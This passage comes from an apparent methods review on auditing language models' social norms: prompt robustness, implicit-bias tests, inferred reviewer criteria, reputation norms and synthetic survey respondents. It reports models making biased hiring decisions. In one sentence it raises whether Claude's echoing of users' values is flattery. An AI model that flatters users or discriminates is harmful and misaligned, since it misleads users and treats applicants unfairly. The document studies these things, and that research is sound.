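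An audit should ask each question both with and without a neutral option, and report both results. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) still uses the two-option prompt almost word for word, but neutral answers are common when models can give them. Across the 24 models in *Mind the Gap*, between 48 and 100 percent of stated preferences were "equal preference" or "depends". Researchers also disagree about the direction in which forced choices distort results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, contrasts Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding of near-random answers with another study's finding that cultural differences became stronger once models could answer freely.

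### When the averages are right and the links are wrong

All the scores so far treat each question separately. Suppose half of a population accepts laughing in an interview and half accepts telling the interviewer a joke. The same people may accept both, or the two opinions may be unrelated. The percentages are the same in either case, so every score above would be too.

Libovický's self-correlation distance measures this difference. For people, it starts from the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions, calculated across respondents. For a model, each complete run through the questionnaire counts as one respondent. The result is two tables of correlations, *r*, with a row and a column for each question, and the distance between them is

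√ Σ (*r*(model) − *r*(people))²,

where the sum runs over all the cells. The size of this number depends on how many questions there are, so it has to be compared with distances between human populations.

Libovický tested four models on 143 questions, using data from six countries. A Mistral model matched American averages best when it reasoned before answering and he sampled its answers repeatedly. Its mean squared difference from those averages, the usual standard of comparison, was 0.022, and the differences between Western countries range from 0.009 to 0.024.

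Its self-correlation distance from Americans, however, was 1.62, while the distances between human populations ran from 0.64 to 0.95. The model's answers to different questions were too strongly correlated, as if everyone with a given view on one political question also held the matching view on the next. A Llama model in the same setup had less accurate averages (0.059) but more realistic correlations (1.29). No setup had a self-correlation distance within the human range.

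The method of picking tokens mattered as much as the choice of model. With the same Mistral model and reasoning prompt, always taking the most probable token raised the mean squared difference from 0.022 to 0.188, more than twice the largest gap between any two of the countries.

These models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The design may also exaggerate the rigidity, because each run was a single conversation in which the model could see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. People in an interview can remember their answers too, though. For now, the result is mainly a reason to check the links between answers whenever a claim depends on them, such as when a researcher uses simulated answers to study which attitudes go together.

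### Are newer models more stable?

How stable a model's answers are seems to depend on what the auditor changes. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) measured how often models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families kept to their most common answer. On questions about values and politics, the models did so 89 percent of the time when the researchers paraphrased the instructions, but only 33 percent of the time when the researchers reordered the options. A model that always chose the first of four options would score 25 percent if each option came first equally often. The study doesn't report the models' versions or sizes, and reordering reduced consistency to 49 percent even on questions with a correct answer, so the figures may not apply to the best current systems.

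In an experiment from October 2026, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* trained models on different mixtures of opinionated text and measured how their agreement with various statements changed. Reversing the order of the answer options usually reversed the direction of the measured change. An auditor who used only one order could have reported that the training made a model more favourable to a view when the other order indicated the opposite.

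Wording seems to affect the strongest models less. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical cases in which values conflict. Rewriting the phrases that expressed the values changed fewer than 9 percent of decisions on average, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 3 percent that changed when the researchers asked the same question again. They also reversed the meaning of the phrases to check that the models were responding to the content. However, detailed medical cases give a model more information than a one-line survey question does, and this test didn't involve reordering options.

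The order of options still affects the answers of larger models, though less. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports order effects in all three of the larger models whose choices it analysed. The smaller models' choices were so inconsistent that the researchers couldn't fit their statistical model to them.

Asking for an explanation can change the answer too. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared direct choices about affordable housing with choices made before or after a short explanation. The order affected the choices of three mid-sized open models, but the effect varied by model. An auditor therefore can't assume that an explanation reveals why the model gave its answer without affecting that answer.

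### Do population estimates have the same problem?

Most of these tests ask a model for its own answer or have it play a single person. A defender of population estimates can reply that estimating a population's average answer is a different task. Small cues in the prompt may change a model's answer to "How appropriate is it to laugh at a job interview?" because the question has no correct answer. If the model is instead asked what average rating Americans would give, there is a correct answer, and a model that has learned it should give it under any reasonable wording.

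Some evidence supports this. Kamal and colleagues found that answers were more consistent on factual questions than on questions about values, for every type of change they tried. Similarly, the typing error barely affected Eriksson and colleagues' population estimates. Asking for a number from 0 to 9 instead of a lettered option also avoids the model's bias toward the letter A, though the model may still be biased toward particular numbers.

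The answers still need checking. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model directly about sex between unmarried adults, it put 0.8 percent of its probability on "morally unacceptable". When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, this rose to 73.9 percent, but only about 31 percent of Russians chose that answer in the survey. Naming the country replaced an evasive answer with a stereotype. Because the prompt asked about "someone", the model may have predicted a typical Russian's answer rather than the average across Russians. An auditor who needs a distribution should ask for the percentage of people who would choose each answer.

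The response format can also affect the answers. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a model played people with stated characteristics and answered questions about retirement. Its answers bunched around a few values when it had to choose from multiples of 10 from 0 to 100, and were distributed more smoothly when it could choose freely within that range. Both formats underestimated the average. The respondents were synthetic, but an auditor who asks a model for an average on a numerical scale also has to choose between these formats.

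So far, few studies have directly tested population estimates from current models, so the reply is plausible but not established. Stability also doesn't show that an answer is accurate. GPT-4.5's estimate for drinking water at an interview would have been just as wrong if the model had given it every time.

### A minimum set of checks

Khan and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their methods before they see any results, as many social scientists now do. Otherwise it is easy to try several formats and report the one that gives the most striking answer. The plan should include at least these checks:

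1. **Ask again.** Repeat the identical prompt to find out how much the answers vary by chance. Use about 100 samples per question to compare averages, and several hundred for the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
2. **Reverse the options.** The researchers behind *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversal moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the reversed order for half of the samples and converted those answers back before scoring. Report the two halves separately too, because combining them can hide the problem.
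3. **Change the labels.** Compare letters, numbers and the full text of each option.
4. **Paraphrase the question.** The team behind *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had five different models each rewrite the prompt and averaged over the versions. They also tried other temperatures, and compared English with Chinese.
5. **Allow a neutral answer.** Run the questions with and without one, and report how often the model chose it and how often it refused.
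6. **Vary the reasoning.** Compare immediate answers with answers that follow an explanation.
7. **Change the meaning.** Replace "job interview" with "party". If the answer stays the same, the model isn't responding to the question, and its stability is worthless.
8. **Score in more than one way.** Use one score for averages and one for distributions, and check the correlations between questions if the claim depends on them.

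Asking each question in two orders, with five paraphrases and two sets of options, and sampling each combination ten times takes 200 requests per question, or 30,000 for the 150 scenarios in the Global Study. This is feasible, since Eriksson and colleagues sent GPT-5 nearly three times as many.

The auditor should then compare the largest shift that changing the format causes in the model's answers with the human difference that the claim relies on. If two countries differ by 0.3 points on laughing at interviews and reversing the options shifts the model's rating by 0.5, the audit can't show which country the model resembles. It may still support a cruder claim, such as that the model rates laughing as less appropriate at an interview than at a party, if this holds in every version of the prompt.

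## Inferring norms from a model's decisions and free text

Post-training can stop a language model from stating a prejudice without removing that prejudice from its choices. GPT-4, for example, overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when it had to assign a young married couple, Julia and Ben, to lead two workshops, one on management and one on weddings, it tended to give Ben the management workshop. A questionnaire would not have revealed this bias, so auditors also look at what models decide and write when not asked about norms.

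It is hard to tell whose norms these implicit readings reveal. GPT-4's choice of Ben could reflect attitudes in society or a tendency the model acquired in training. In a real conversation, it could also be a response to what the user seems to want.

### Stereotypes in models that seem unbiased

The workshop example comes from *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The researchers first gave GPT-4 three standard tests of bias and found little or none. One test includes questions that don't give enough information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people didn't work hard enough to keep a job. For 98 percent of these questions, GPT-4 correctly answered that it couldn't tell.

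The researchers then turned the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words, into a prompt. It lists words about home and work in random order and tells the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no stereotype. If Julia gets six home words and two work words, and Ben gets one home word and five work words, the score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1, or about 0.58.

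The models showed stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. In one response, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words, such as "joyful", and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

In a second test, each model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned each person a job, topic or task. On average, the models disadvantaged the marginalised group in more than half of their decisions, though the effect was weaker than in the word test. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs. It was much less biased when it gave yes-or-no answers about one person at a time, so auditors looking for this kind of bias should ask for comparisons.

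GPT-4's word associations also predicted its decisions. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt, so its word associations may have influenced its decisions.

These results are good evidence about the models but weaker evidence about society. The direction of the bias usually matched stereotypes that psychologists have measured in people, and eight models that broke ties at random wouldn't agree in this way. The size of the bias is harder to interpret. The word test has no neutral option, whereas the test on which GPT-4 did well lets a model answer that it can't tell. GPT-4 also completes the whole list in one reply, so a slight initial preference could become a consistent pattern. Bai and colleagues note that people associate "black" with unpleasant words less consistently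 than GPT-4 does. They also warn against comparing the scores directly with human ones, which depend on reaction times.

A stereotype isn't a norm, as the link between "nurse" and "woman" in word embeddings showed. To learn about the norm, an auditor would still have to ask people whether they approve of women in management.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can develop new biases of their own, so not every bias in a model's decisions has to come from people. Decisions can also be too inconsistent for an auditor to infer a single norm from them. In 2024, Jain and colleagues found that the models of the time gave inconsistent advice about calling the police.

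### Reasoning can change the bias

Letting a model reason before it answers can change the result a great deal. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on newer models, using the 15 stereotypes that had produced the most consistent bias. They ran each test 50 times per model, with and without reasoning. These are the average scores:

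| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning reduced the scores of the Claude and OpenAI models by more than two thirds but had no significant effect on the other two. The OpenAI comparison uses two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of that difference. Society's stereotypes don't change when a model uses reasoning, so the score can't be a direct measure of them.

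A second experiment helps explain the drop. Some words are neutral in themselves but usually appear near pleasant or unpleasant ones. For example, people write about causing damage and restoring peace, so "cause" has unpleasant associations and "restore" has pleasant ones. Reasoning didn't produce a similar drop in the models' associations with such words, so it doesn't seem to weaken everything a model has learned from text. The models may handle social stereotypes differently because post-training taught them to, though the experiment can't confirm this.

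The right setting depends on the claim. An auditor who wants to know how a hiring system will treat applicants should test it exactly as the employer will run it. For studying associations in human writing, a model without reasoning or post-training is a better choice, because both interfere.

### Looking for rules that people don't state

The stereotypes in these tests were already familiar to psychologists. Bao and colleagues instead used models to look for rules that nobody has written down. They studied what reviewers of scientific papers reward, in five steps:

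1. They collected 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, mostly in computer science, along with the reviewers' scores and comments. GPT-4o wrote a structured summary of each paper.
2. They paired papers from the same conference whose scores differed by more than one standard deviation. This gave over 14 million pairs, of which they used a random 5,000.
3. They showed 50 pairs to o3-mini, another OpenAI model, told it which paper in each pair had scored lower, and had it propose five reasons. One was that the lower-scoring paper was less theoretically rigorous.
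4. For every reason and every pair, they asked a model whether the higher-scoring paper was better in that respect, and how confident it was from 0 to 10. They asked three times and weighted the votes by confidence. If the model answered yes with confidences of 4 and 3 and no with a confidence of 9, the result was no.
5. They collected the pairs that no reason had explained, showed the model 50 of them, and asked for five new reasons. They tested these on all the pairs, and repeated the process until fewer than 5 percent remained unexplained.

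After four rounds, the model had proposed 20 reasons, and 97 percent of the pairs matched at least one of them. To get the model's initial criteria for comparison, the researchers also asked o3-mini 250 times for 20 reasons without showing it any papers.

The two sets of criteria were quite different. The table shows two of the criteria that lost the most importance once the model saw the papers, followed by the five that gained the most:

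| The lower-scoring paper … | Initial lists that include this | Pairs it explains | Review comments that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| is not theoretically rigorous | 92% | 18% | 57% |
| tests robustness too little | 84% | 28% | 53% |
| doesn't explain its place in the literature | 30% | 65% | 50% |
| has too complicated a presentation | 14% | 50% | 45% |
| says too little about social and ethical aspects | 18% | 55% | 2% |
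| requires a lot of background knowledge | 2% | 59% | 7% |
| connects poorly with adjacent fields | 6% | 77% | 1% |

(The paper's figures of 61 and 21 percent for the last five criteria are averages of the last two columns, not shares of a total.)

Across all 20 criteria, how often reviewers mentioned a criterion correlated at 0.49 with how often it appeared in the initial lists, but at −0.14 with the share of pairs it explained. The researchers also had GPT-4o record whether each comment praised, criticised or ignored each aspect. These records explained only 6 percent of the variance in the scores. The researchers conclude, mainly from these figures, that reviewers reward storytelling without saying so, meaning how a paper is presented and how it connects with other work.

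### Are these really the reviewers' rules?

Coverage of 97 percent sounds impressive, but it's easy to reach. Suppose a criterion applies to a random half of the pairs. It leaves half of them unexplained, a second unrelated criterion leaves a quarter, and five such criteria leave only 1/32:

1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.97.

If the study's 20 criteria had been unrelated and each had applied as often as reported, together they would have covered more than 99.9 percent of the pairs. The search also continues until coverage passes 95 percent, so coverage will be high in any search that finishes.

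A simple control would show whether the criteria are related to the scores. The researchers could randomly swap which paper in each pair counts as the higher-scoring one, then repeat the votes. If the criteria still covered about 97 percent of the pairs, the original coverage would give no information about reviewers. The control would also give a baseline for each criterion. Connections with adjacent fields explained 77 percent of the real pairs, which would be meaningful if they explained only 40 percent of the shuffled ones. The paper's appendices cover other models, new pairs and full texts, but none includes this control.

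The omission matters because the same kind of model proposed the criteria and judged them. In each vote, the model was also asked whether the higher-scoring paper was better, so a tendency to say yes to vague criteria would make those criteria look powerful. Asking the reverse question as well would reveal this tendency.

The reviewers' comments don't fit the conclusion very well either. About half of them mention a paper's presentation or its place in the literature, the two criteria closest to storytelling. The negative correlation depends on the other three criteria at the bottom of the table, which the comments rarely mention. Without those three, the correlation is 0.16. With only 20 criteria, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

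Praise for a paper's presentation or its place in the literature also had no detectable relationship with its score. The five aspects that did, including novelty and rigour, all concern the work itself. There are more ordinary explanations for the 6 percent than hidden rules. The coding recorded whether a comment praised or criticised something, but not how strongly, and some reviewers are more generous than others. The model's criteria cover 97 percent of pairs, but this doesn't establish the researchers' suggestion that they account for almost all of the remaining variance in scores.

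Bao and colleagues' conclusion could well be true. The scores are real human judgements, and the printed voting prompt doesn't show them to the model. Models from DeepSeek, Google and Mistral produced similar results, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.22, compared with −0.14 originally. The 20 criteria also explained over 95 percent of 5,000 new pairs, and each criterion's share was similar to before. Earlier research found that reviewers for social science journals put more emphasis on how a study frames its question than on its methods. But the replications also lack the missing control, and different models can have the same tendencies.

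So far, the study shows which criteria models use to explain reviewers' scores. It is a good hypothesis that reviewers use them too, and researchers could test it by giving reviewers two versions of a paper that differ only in how they tell the story. The study's proposals to publicise these criteria and build tools that display them depend on the hypothesis passing such a test.

### Judging who deserves help

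An auditor can also infer a rule from many small judgements without asking about the rule itself. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short prompts in which one person either helps another or refuses to. Each prompt states whether the person in need has a good or bad reputation, and the model must call the potential helper "good" or "bad".

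The researchers studied indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with good reputations and earn good reputations by helping. In this field, a social norm is a rule for assigning reputations. It consists of four probabilities of judging a person good, one for each combination of the person's action (helping or refusing) and the recipient's reputation (good or bad). A model's norm is therefore the share of "good" verdicts it gives in each case.

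All but one of the models broadly agreed about recipients with good reputations: helping them is good and refusing is bad. They disagreed about recipients with bad reputations, where researchers distinguish four well-known norms. The last column shows how often people cooperated in a simulation in which everyone followed the norm and agreed on everyone's reputation:

| Norm | Helping a "bad" person is … | Refusing to help is … | Cooperation |
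|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | good | bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Most of the models fell between image score and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Models from the same company sometimes differed a lot, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

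These differences give reason to doubt that the models simply reproduce a norm from society. If they all summarised the same human rule accurately, they should agree as much about people with bad reputations as about people with good ones. People may also disagree about those with bad reputations, but the main analysis includes no human judgements, so we can't tell which model is closest to human opinion, or whose opinion it is closest to.

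The verdicts also depended on details that the four norms leave out. Almost all of the models changed their judgements to some extent with the gender and apparent cultural background of the names. Context mattered more, and the models were less certain about vague prompts like "Liam needs help" than about someone who needs money to eat. Claude 3.5 Haiku was fairly consistent, while Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B were sensitive to names, phrasing and context. An average over thousands of prompts can hide this variation, so an auditor should report it along with the average norm.

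The study predicts how models would affect society, but it doesn't describe people's norms. The simulation assumes that everyone consults the same model and adopts its verdicts. Even then, the results depend on how well information spreads. When people hold private opinions about each other's reputations, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm falls almost to zero, because people who disagree about who is bad also disagree about who was right to refuse help. Image score does better in that case because it doesn't depend on the recipient's reputation.

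Instructions also changed the norms. When the researchers told a smaller set of models to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image score, although that norm produces much less cooperation than stern judging when reputations are public.

### Values in real conversations

The tests so far used situations that researchers invented or chose, but companies can also study what their models say to real users. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer required interpretation and didn't rest mainly on facts.

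To protect privacy, a Claude model read the conversations and labelled the values in them. The researchers counted any consideration that seemed to guide a response as a value. This definition is broader than a general standard for judging actions and includes things like "clarity". They found 3,307 different values in Claude's responses and 2,483 in what users wrote.

Claude most often expressed helpfulness (in 23.4 percent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9 percent) and transparency (17.4 percent). These values fit the job Anthropic trained Claude to do, but few people would name professionalism among their society's highest values. Other values depended on the topic. Claude was unusually likely to express "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice, for example, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

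The values that users expressed are more promising as evidence about people, but they must be interpreted carefully. The most common was authenticity, at 3.8 percent, which appeared most often when people were creating marketing content, writing fiction or working on their careers. Someone who wants an advertisement to sound authentic isn't necessarily expressing a view about how people should live. The sample also includes only people who chose to use Claude that week, so it doesn't represent any country's population.

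An auditor also can't directly compare the list of Claude's values with the list of users' values, because the researchers counted Claude's values even when they were only implied, but counted a user's values only when the user stated them. If a user choosing between a resort and a campsite for a family reunion says that the reunion should strengthen family bonds, but doesn't mention wanting to keep the trip affordable for poorer relatives, only the first value counts.

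Users also influence the values that Claude expresses. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed the same value as the user in 20.1 percent of cases, compared with 1.2 percent when it strongly resisted them. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is sensible adaptation or flattery. Either way, an auditor who reads only Claude's side of the conversation may attribute a user's value to the model. Claude also labeled its own conversations, which may bias the labels toward helpfulness. Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 98.8 percent of the cases they checked, but it is easier to agree that a label fits than to notice that one is missing.

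Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, did more to separate the model's influence from that of its users. It analysed 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three models and 20 languages, and controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. With these controls, Claude Opus 4.7 still leaned towards caution and depth, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was warmer and more deferential. The differences between models were small, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they are hard to attribute to users or to society because all three models handled comparable requests.

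The values Claude expressed also varied by language, with the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Part of the explanation may be that Hindi speakers expect more warmth, but Anthropic can't yet tell whether the cause is conversational norms or differences in the amount and type of training text. When Durmus and colleagues translated survey questions into other languages, the model's answers didn't come to resemble those of people who speak those languages. An auditor would need evidence from Hindi speakers before calling the extra warmth in Hindi a cultural norm.

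### Comparing advice with a human panel

*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) compares models' free text with what people said about the same situations. None of the studies of decisions and conversations above does this. The paper uses a Danish radio programme, *Sara og Monopolet*. Since 2003, listeners have sent the programme personal dilemmas, and a panel, usually of three guests, has discussed what they should do. The researchers extracted 3,023 dilemmas from 347 episodes and gave them to several models. Each prompt contained only the dilemma and a question such as "What should I do?", with no list of options and no sign that it was a test.

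One listener's wife wears headphones almost all the time, even when the family is together, and he wonders whether he may ask her to take them off. Suppose the panel tells him to explain how he feels and to agree on some hours without headphones, but advises against hiding them. A model also suggests talking and agreeing on hours, but then recommends hiding the headphones and seeing a counsellor. (This advice is invented.)

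The method first extracts each suggestion and whether the speaker was for or against it. A second model then matches suggestions that describe the same action under the same conditions. If *A* is the number of matched pairs on which the two sides agree and *C* is the number on which they disagree, the two scores are

stated agreement = *A* / (number of model suggestions + number of panel suggestions)

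explicit agreement = *A* / (*A* + *C*).

Here the model makes four suggestions and the panel makes three. They agree on two and disagree on one, so stated agreement is 2/7, or 0.29, and explicit agreement is 2/3, or 0.67. The overall score is the average of the two, 0.48.

Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small open model, did best with an average of 0.568. GPT-5 scored 0.521, and Odin Large, from a Danish company, came last of the five ranked models with 0.484. Agreement was higher on some topics, such as noisy neighbours and shared homes.

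If each suggestion matches at most one other, two identical sets of advice would have an overall score of only 0.75. Their stated agreement would be 0.5, because the formula counts each matched pair once but counts the suggestions on both sides. A score of 0.568 therefore doesn't mean that the model agreed with the panel 57 percent of the time.

The ranking may also partly reflect style. Mistral Small tended to give shorter and vaguer advice, whereas the larger Mistral model wrote long lists of instructions. Every extra suggestion that the panel didn't make lowers stated agreement, even if the panel would have approved of it. A model can therefore improve its score by being brief, even if its advice reflects Danish norms no more accurately.

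The automated steps add some noise. Annotators found a problem in 74 of the 300 extracted dilemmas they checked, most often missing information, but they found mistakes in only 4.2 percent of the matches. Gemma 3, which did the matching, was also one of the models in the ranking.

Even so, this method comes closer than the others to testing a claim about society, because each piece of advice can be compared with a human answer. But those answers come from a small part of society. The guests are often celebrities or politicians, they know the public is listening, and the producers probably prefer entertaining dilemmas to typical ones. Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's advice may reflect what people find acceptable to say in public more than the full range of Danish norms. The ranking also includes only models, so we don't know whether 0.568 is good. Giving the same dilemmas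 to a second panel would show how closely two groups of Danes agree.

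## Comparing estimates for one society with survey data

Suppose a language model estimates that Americans would rate laughing at a job interview 3.2 on average, and the average in a survey is 3.9. Whether that 0.7-point gap is small depends on how precise the survey is and how close someone could get without the model. By these standards, models estimate average American norms very well but are much worse at reproducing how Americans differ from each other.

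### Building the comparison

The model and the respondents should receive the same scenarios and the same scale. Strimling and colleagues met both conditions, and their prompt also explained how to read the scenarios. For example, "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not writing on its surface.

The population in the prompt should also match the people who took the survey. The researchers recruited 555 Americans through Prolific, an online platform, aiming for a balance of gender, age, political ideology and education. These participants aren't a random sample of Americans, so an audit report should describe how they were recruited.

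Each participant rated 50 of the 555 scenarios, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The median standard error, which indicates how far a survey average is likely to be from the population average, was 0.32 points. Even a model that predicted the population averages exactly would therefore miss the survey averages by roughly a quarter of a point. Halving the standard error would require four times as many respondents.

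An auditor can also measure this noise directly by splitting the respondents into two random halves and comparing their averages. Dillion, Liu and colleagues did this in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) with 727 Americans who had rated moral scenarios from −4 to 4. The two halves differed by 0.23 points on average, so an error of that size is no reason to doubt a model.

The auditor then needs a baseline to compare the model with, and the right one depends on the claim. For a claim about averages, the baseline can be how far one person's ratings typically are from everyone's average. For a claim about individuals or groups, a better baseline is a demographic lookup, which uses real survey data to predict that each person will give the most common answer among people of the same age, sex, education and so on. If the model is no more accurate than the lookup, it adds nothing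 to what the auditor could learn from those data.

### Average norms in the United States

GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89 percent of the variance in the average ratings of the 555 scenarios, and they were closer to those averages than any participant's own ratings were. Three newer models did nearly as well:

| Model | Average error (points) | Participants it beat | Participants it beat after rounding |
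|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column rounds the models' estimates to whole numbers, because participants could only answer in whole numbers.

GPT-5 explained more of the variance than GPT-4.5 (91 percent) but had a larger average error. This is possible because shifting every rating by the same amount doesn't change the correlation. A model that rated everything exactly one point too high would have a perfect correlation but an average error of one point. Auditors should report both the variance explained and the average error.

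The models' training text might have included similar ratings, since psychologists have been pairing behaviours with situations since 1974. Dillion and colleagues' results suggest that memorisation explains little of such success. The researchers compared four models' moral ratings with people's average ratings of 72 scenarios from earlier studies and 72 new ones. The correlations were 0.97 to 0.98 for the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 for the new ones, and the average error wasn't significantly larger for the new ones.

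A small average error doesn't mean that every estimate is good. All but ten of GPT-4.5's estimates were within 2.44 points of the survey average, but some of the rest were badly wrong. The table shows five of those ten scenarios, with the other models' estimates for comparison:

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
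| Read in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Write at a job interview | 4.94 | 7.37 | 7.45 | 1.25 | 8.00 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

Only GPT-4.5 made a mistake in rating waving to a friend. It may have processed the item as waving at a friend who wasn't there, though this is a guess. An auditor could have caught the mistake by comparing the rating with a second model's. When one model rates writing at a job interview 1.25 and another rates it 8.00, at least one of them must be wrong.

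The last two rows are more worrying, because all four models made the same mistake. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books often show couples kissing in cinemas but not the people sitting behind them. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but it is probably the most considerate way to talk during a film. An auditor who compared the models' answers only with one another would have found rough agreement and no reason to suspect a problem.

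### Did the models really beat people?

The comparison with individuals is somewhat unfair because the models estimated the average rating, while people gave their own ratings. Suppose half of the participants rate a behaviour 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so everyone is off by two points. A model that answers 5 scores better than every participant, even if they all know what the average is.

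Strimling and colleagues argued in their defence that people's ratings mostly reflect a shared standard, but acknowledged that giving people and models the same task would be a fairer test. They did this in a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, in which 320 people estimated the average ratings of the same scenarios. Six models clearly outperformed the average person. This answers the main objection, though beating the average person is a more modest result than beating all 555. Even when estimating an average, many people gave extreme answers, as if each behaviour were simply right or wrong.

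The follow-up also found that averaging many people's estimates made them much more accurate, because people's different mistakes partly cancel out. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their estimates helped very little.

A formula shows how much this matters. If *k* estimates have equally large errors, and the errors of any two of them correlate at *ρ*, then

typical error of the average = typical error of one estimate × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*).

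In Strimling and colleagues' data, the correlations between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.49. At that correlation, averaging four models would reduce the typical error to 79 percent of a single model's, and adding more models could never bring it below 70 percent. The gain over the best single model is smaller, because the average includes weaker models. If people's errors were uncorrelated, averaging four people would halve the error, and averaging 100 would reduce it to a tenth.

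People and models also make different mistakes, so the follow-up got its best results by combining their estimates. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a task that used headlines chosen to elicit bias. Simply averaging several models could make their bias worse, and groups of models soon stopped improving as they grew. The paper reports that mixed groups eventually did better than groups of only people or only models.

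Combining people's estimates won't help when they share a mistake. For example, Americans greatly underestimate how many other Americans worry about climate change, so averaging more of their guesses would give a more precise estimate that is still much too low.

An auditor who can recruit people should also consider asking them for their own ratings. The survey's standard error implies that individual ratings typically differed from the average by about two points, so the average of fewer than ten people's ratings would be about as accurate as GPT-4.5. Asking people is probably better for a handful of norms, but the model saves a lot of work for 555 scenarios, which would require several thousand ratings.

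### From averages to the spread of opinion

An auditor who needs the spread of opinion as well as the average can ask the model directly how people's answers vary. Dillion and colleagues tested whether this works better than asking the model the same question repeatedly.

The researchers compared estimates from several methods with the real distributions of answers. The methods included asking a model for a rating 500 times, asking once for the share of people who would choose each of the nine ratings, and asking for the average and standard deviation and constructing a distribution from them. Asking directly about the distribution generally worked better than asking repeatedly for a rating, but the best method depended on the model. GPT-5 did well when asked for shares, whereas GPT-3.5 did badly with shares and better with the average and standard deviation. Qwen-3-32B, an open model, gave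 usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

The models also predicted fairly well which scenarios people would disagree about, but they estimated the error in their own ratings poorly. An auditor can therefore use a model's estimate of how much people's ratings vary to find norms that may be in dispute, but the model's confidence is not a reliable way to find its mistakes.

### Synthetic respondents

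Many researchers and companies use synthetic respondents because they want individual answers they can analyse like survey data, not just a distribution. The evidence so far suggests that synthetic respondents can produce averages that look right while misrepresenting how people differ.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models' answers with those of real survey respondents. For the United States, they used ten questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as trust, gender roles and confidence in institutions. For other countries, they used 16 questions from the World Values Survey. They gave the models the demographic details of about 100 respondents per question. They also built a demographic lookup from other respondents' answers.

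On the American questions, the lookup predicted 58.9 percent of answers correctly. The best language model matched it, and logistic regression, a standard statistical model, reached 62.2 percent. On the World Values Survey, the lookup was correct 38.8 percent of the time, while the language models were correct 17.0 to 24.9 percent of the time when asked for a single answer.

The models matched the distribution of answers across the whole sample much better. When asked for the probability of each answer to the American questions, three of the four models gave distributions whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real ones was below 0.02, on a scale from zero (a perfect match) to one. An auditor who checked only these distributions would have concluded that the synthetic respondents worked.

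But the models made demographics look far too important. The researchers measured the share of variance in people's answers that a characteristic explains:

*η*² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variance in real Americans' confidence in banks, but as much as 67 percent of the variance in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, political views explained about 10 percent of the variance among real people and 60 to 69 percent among the models.

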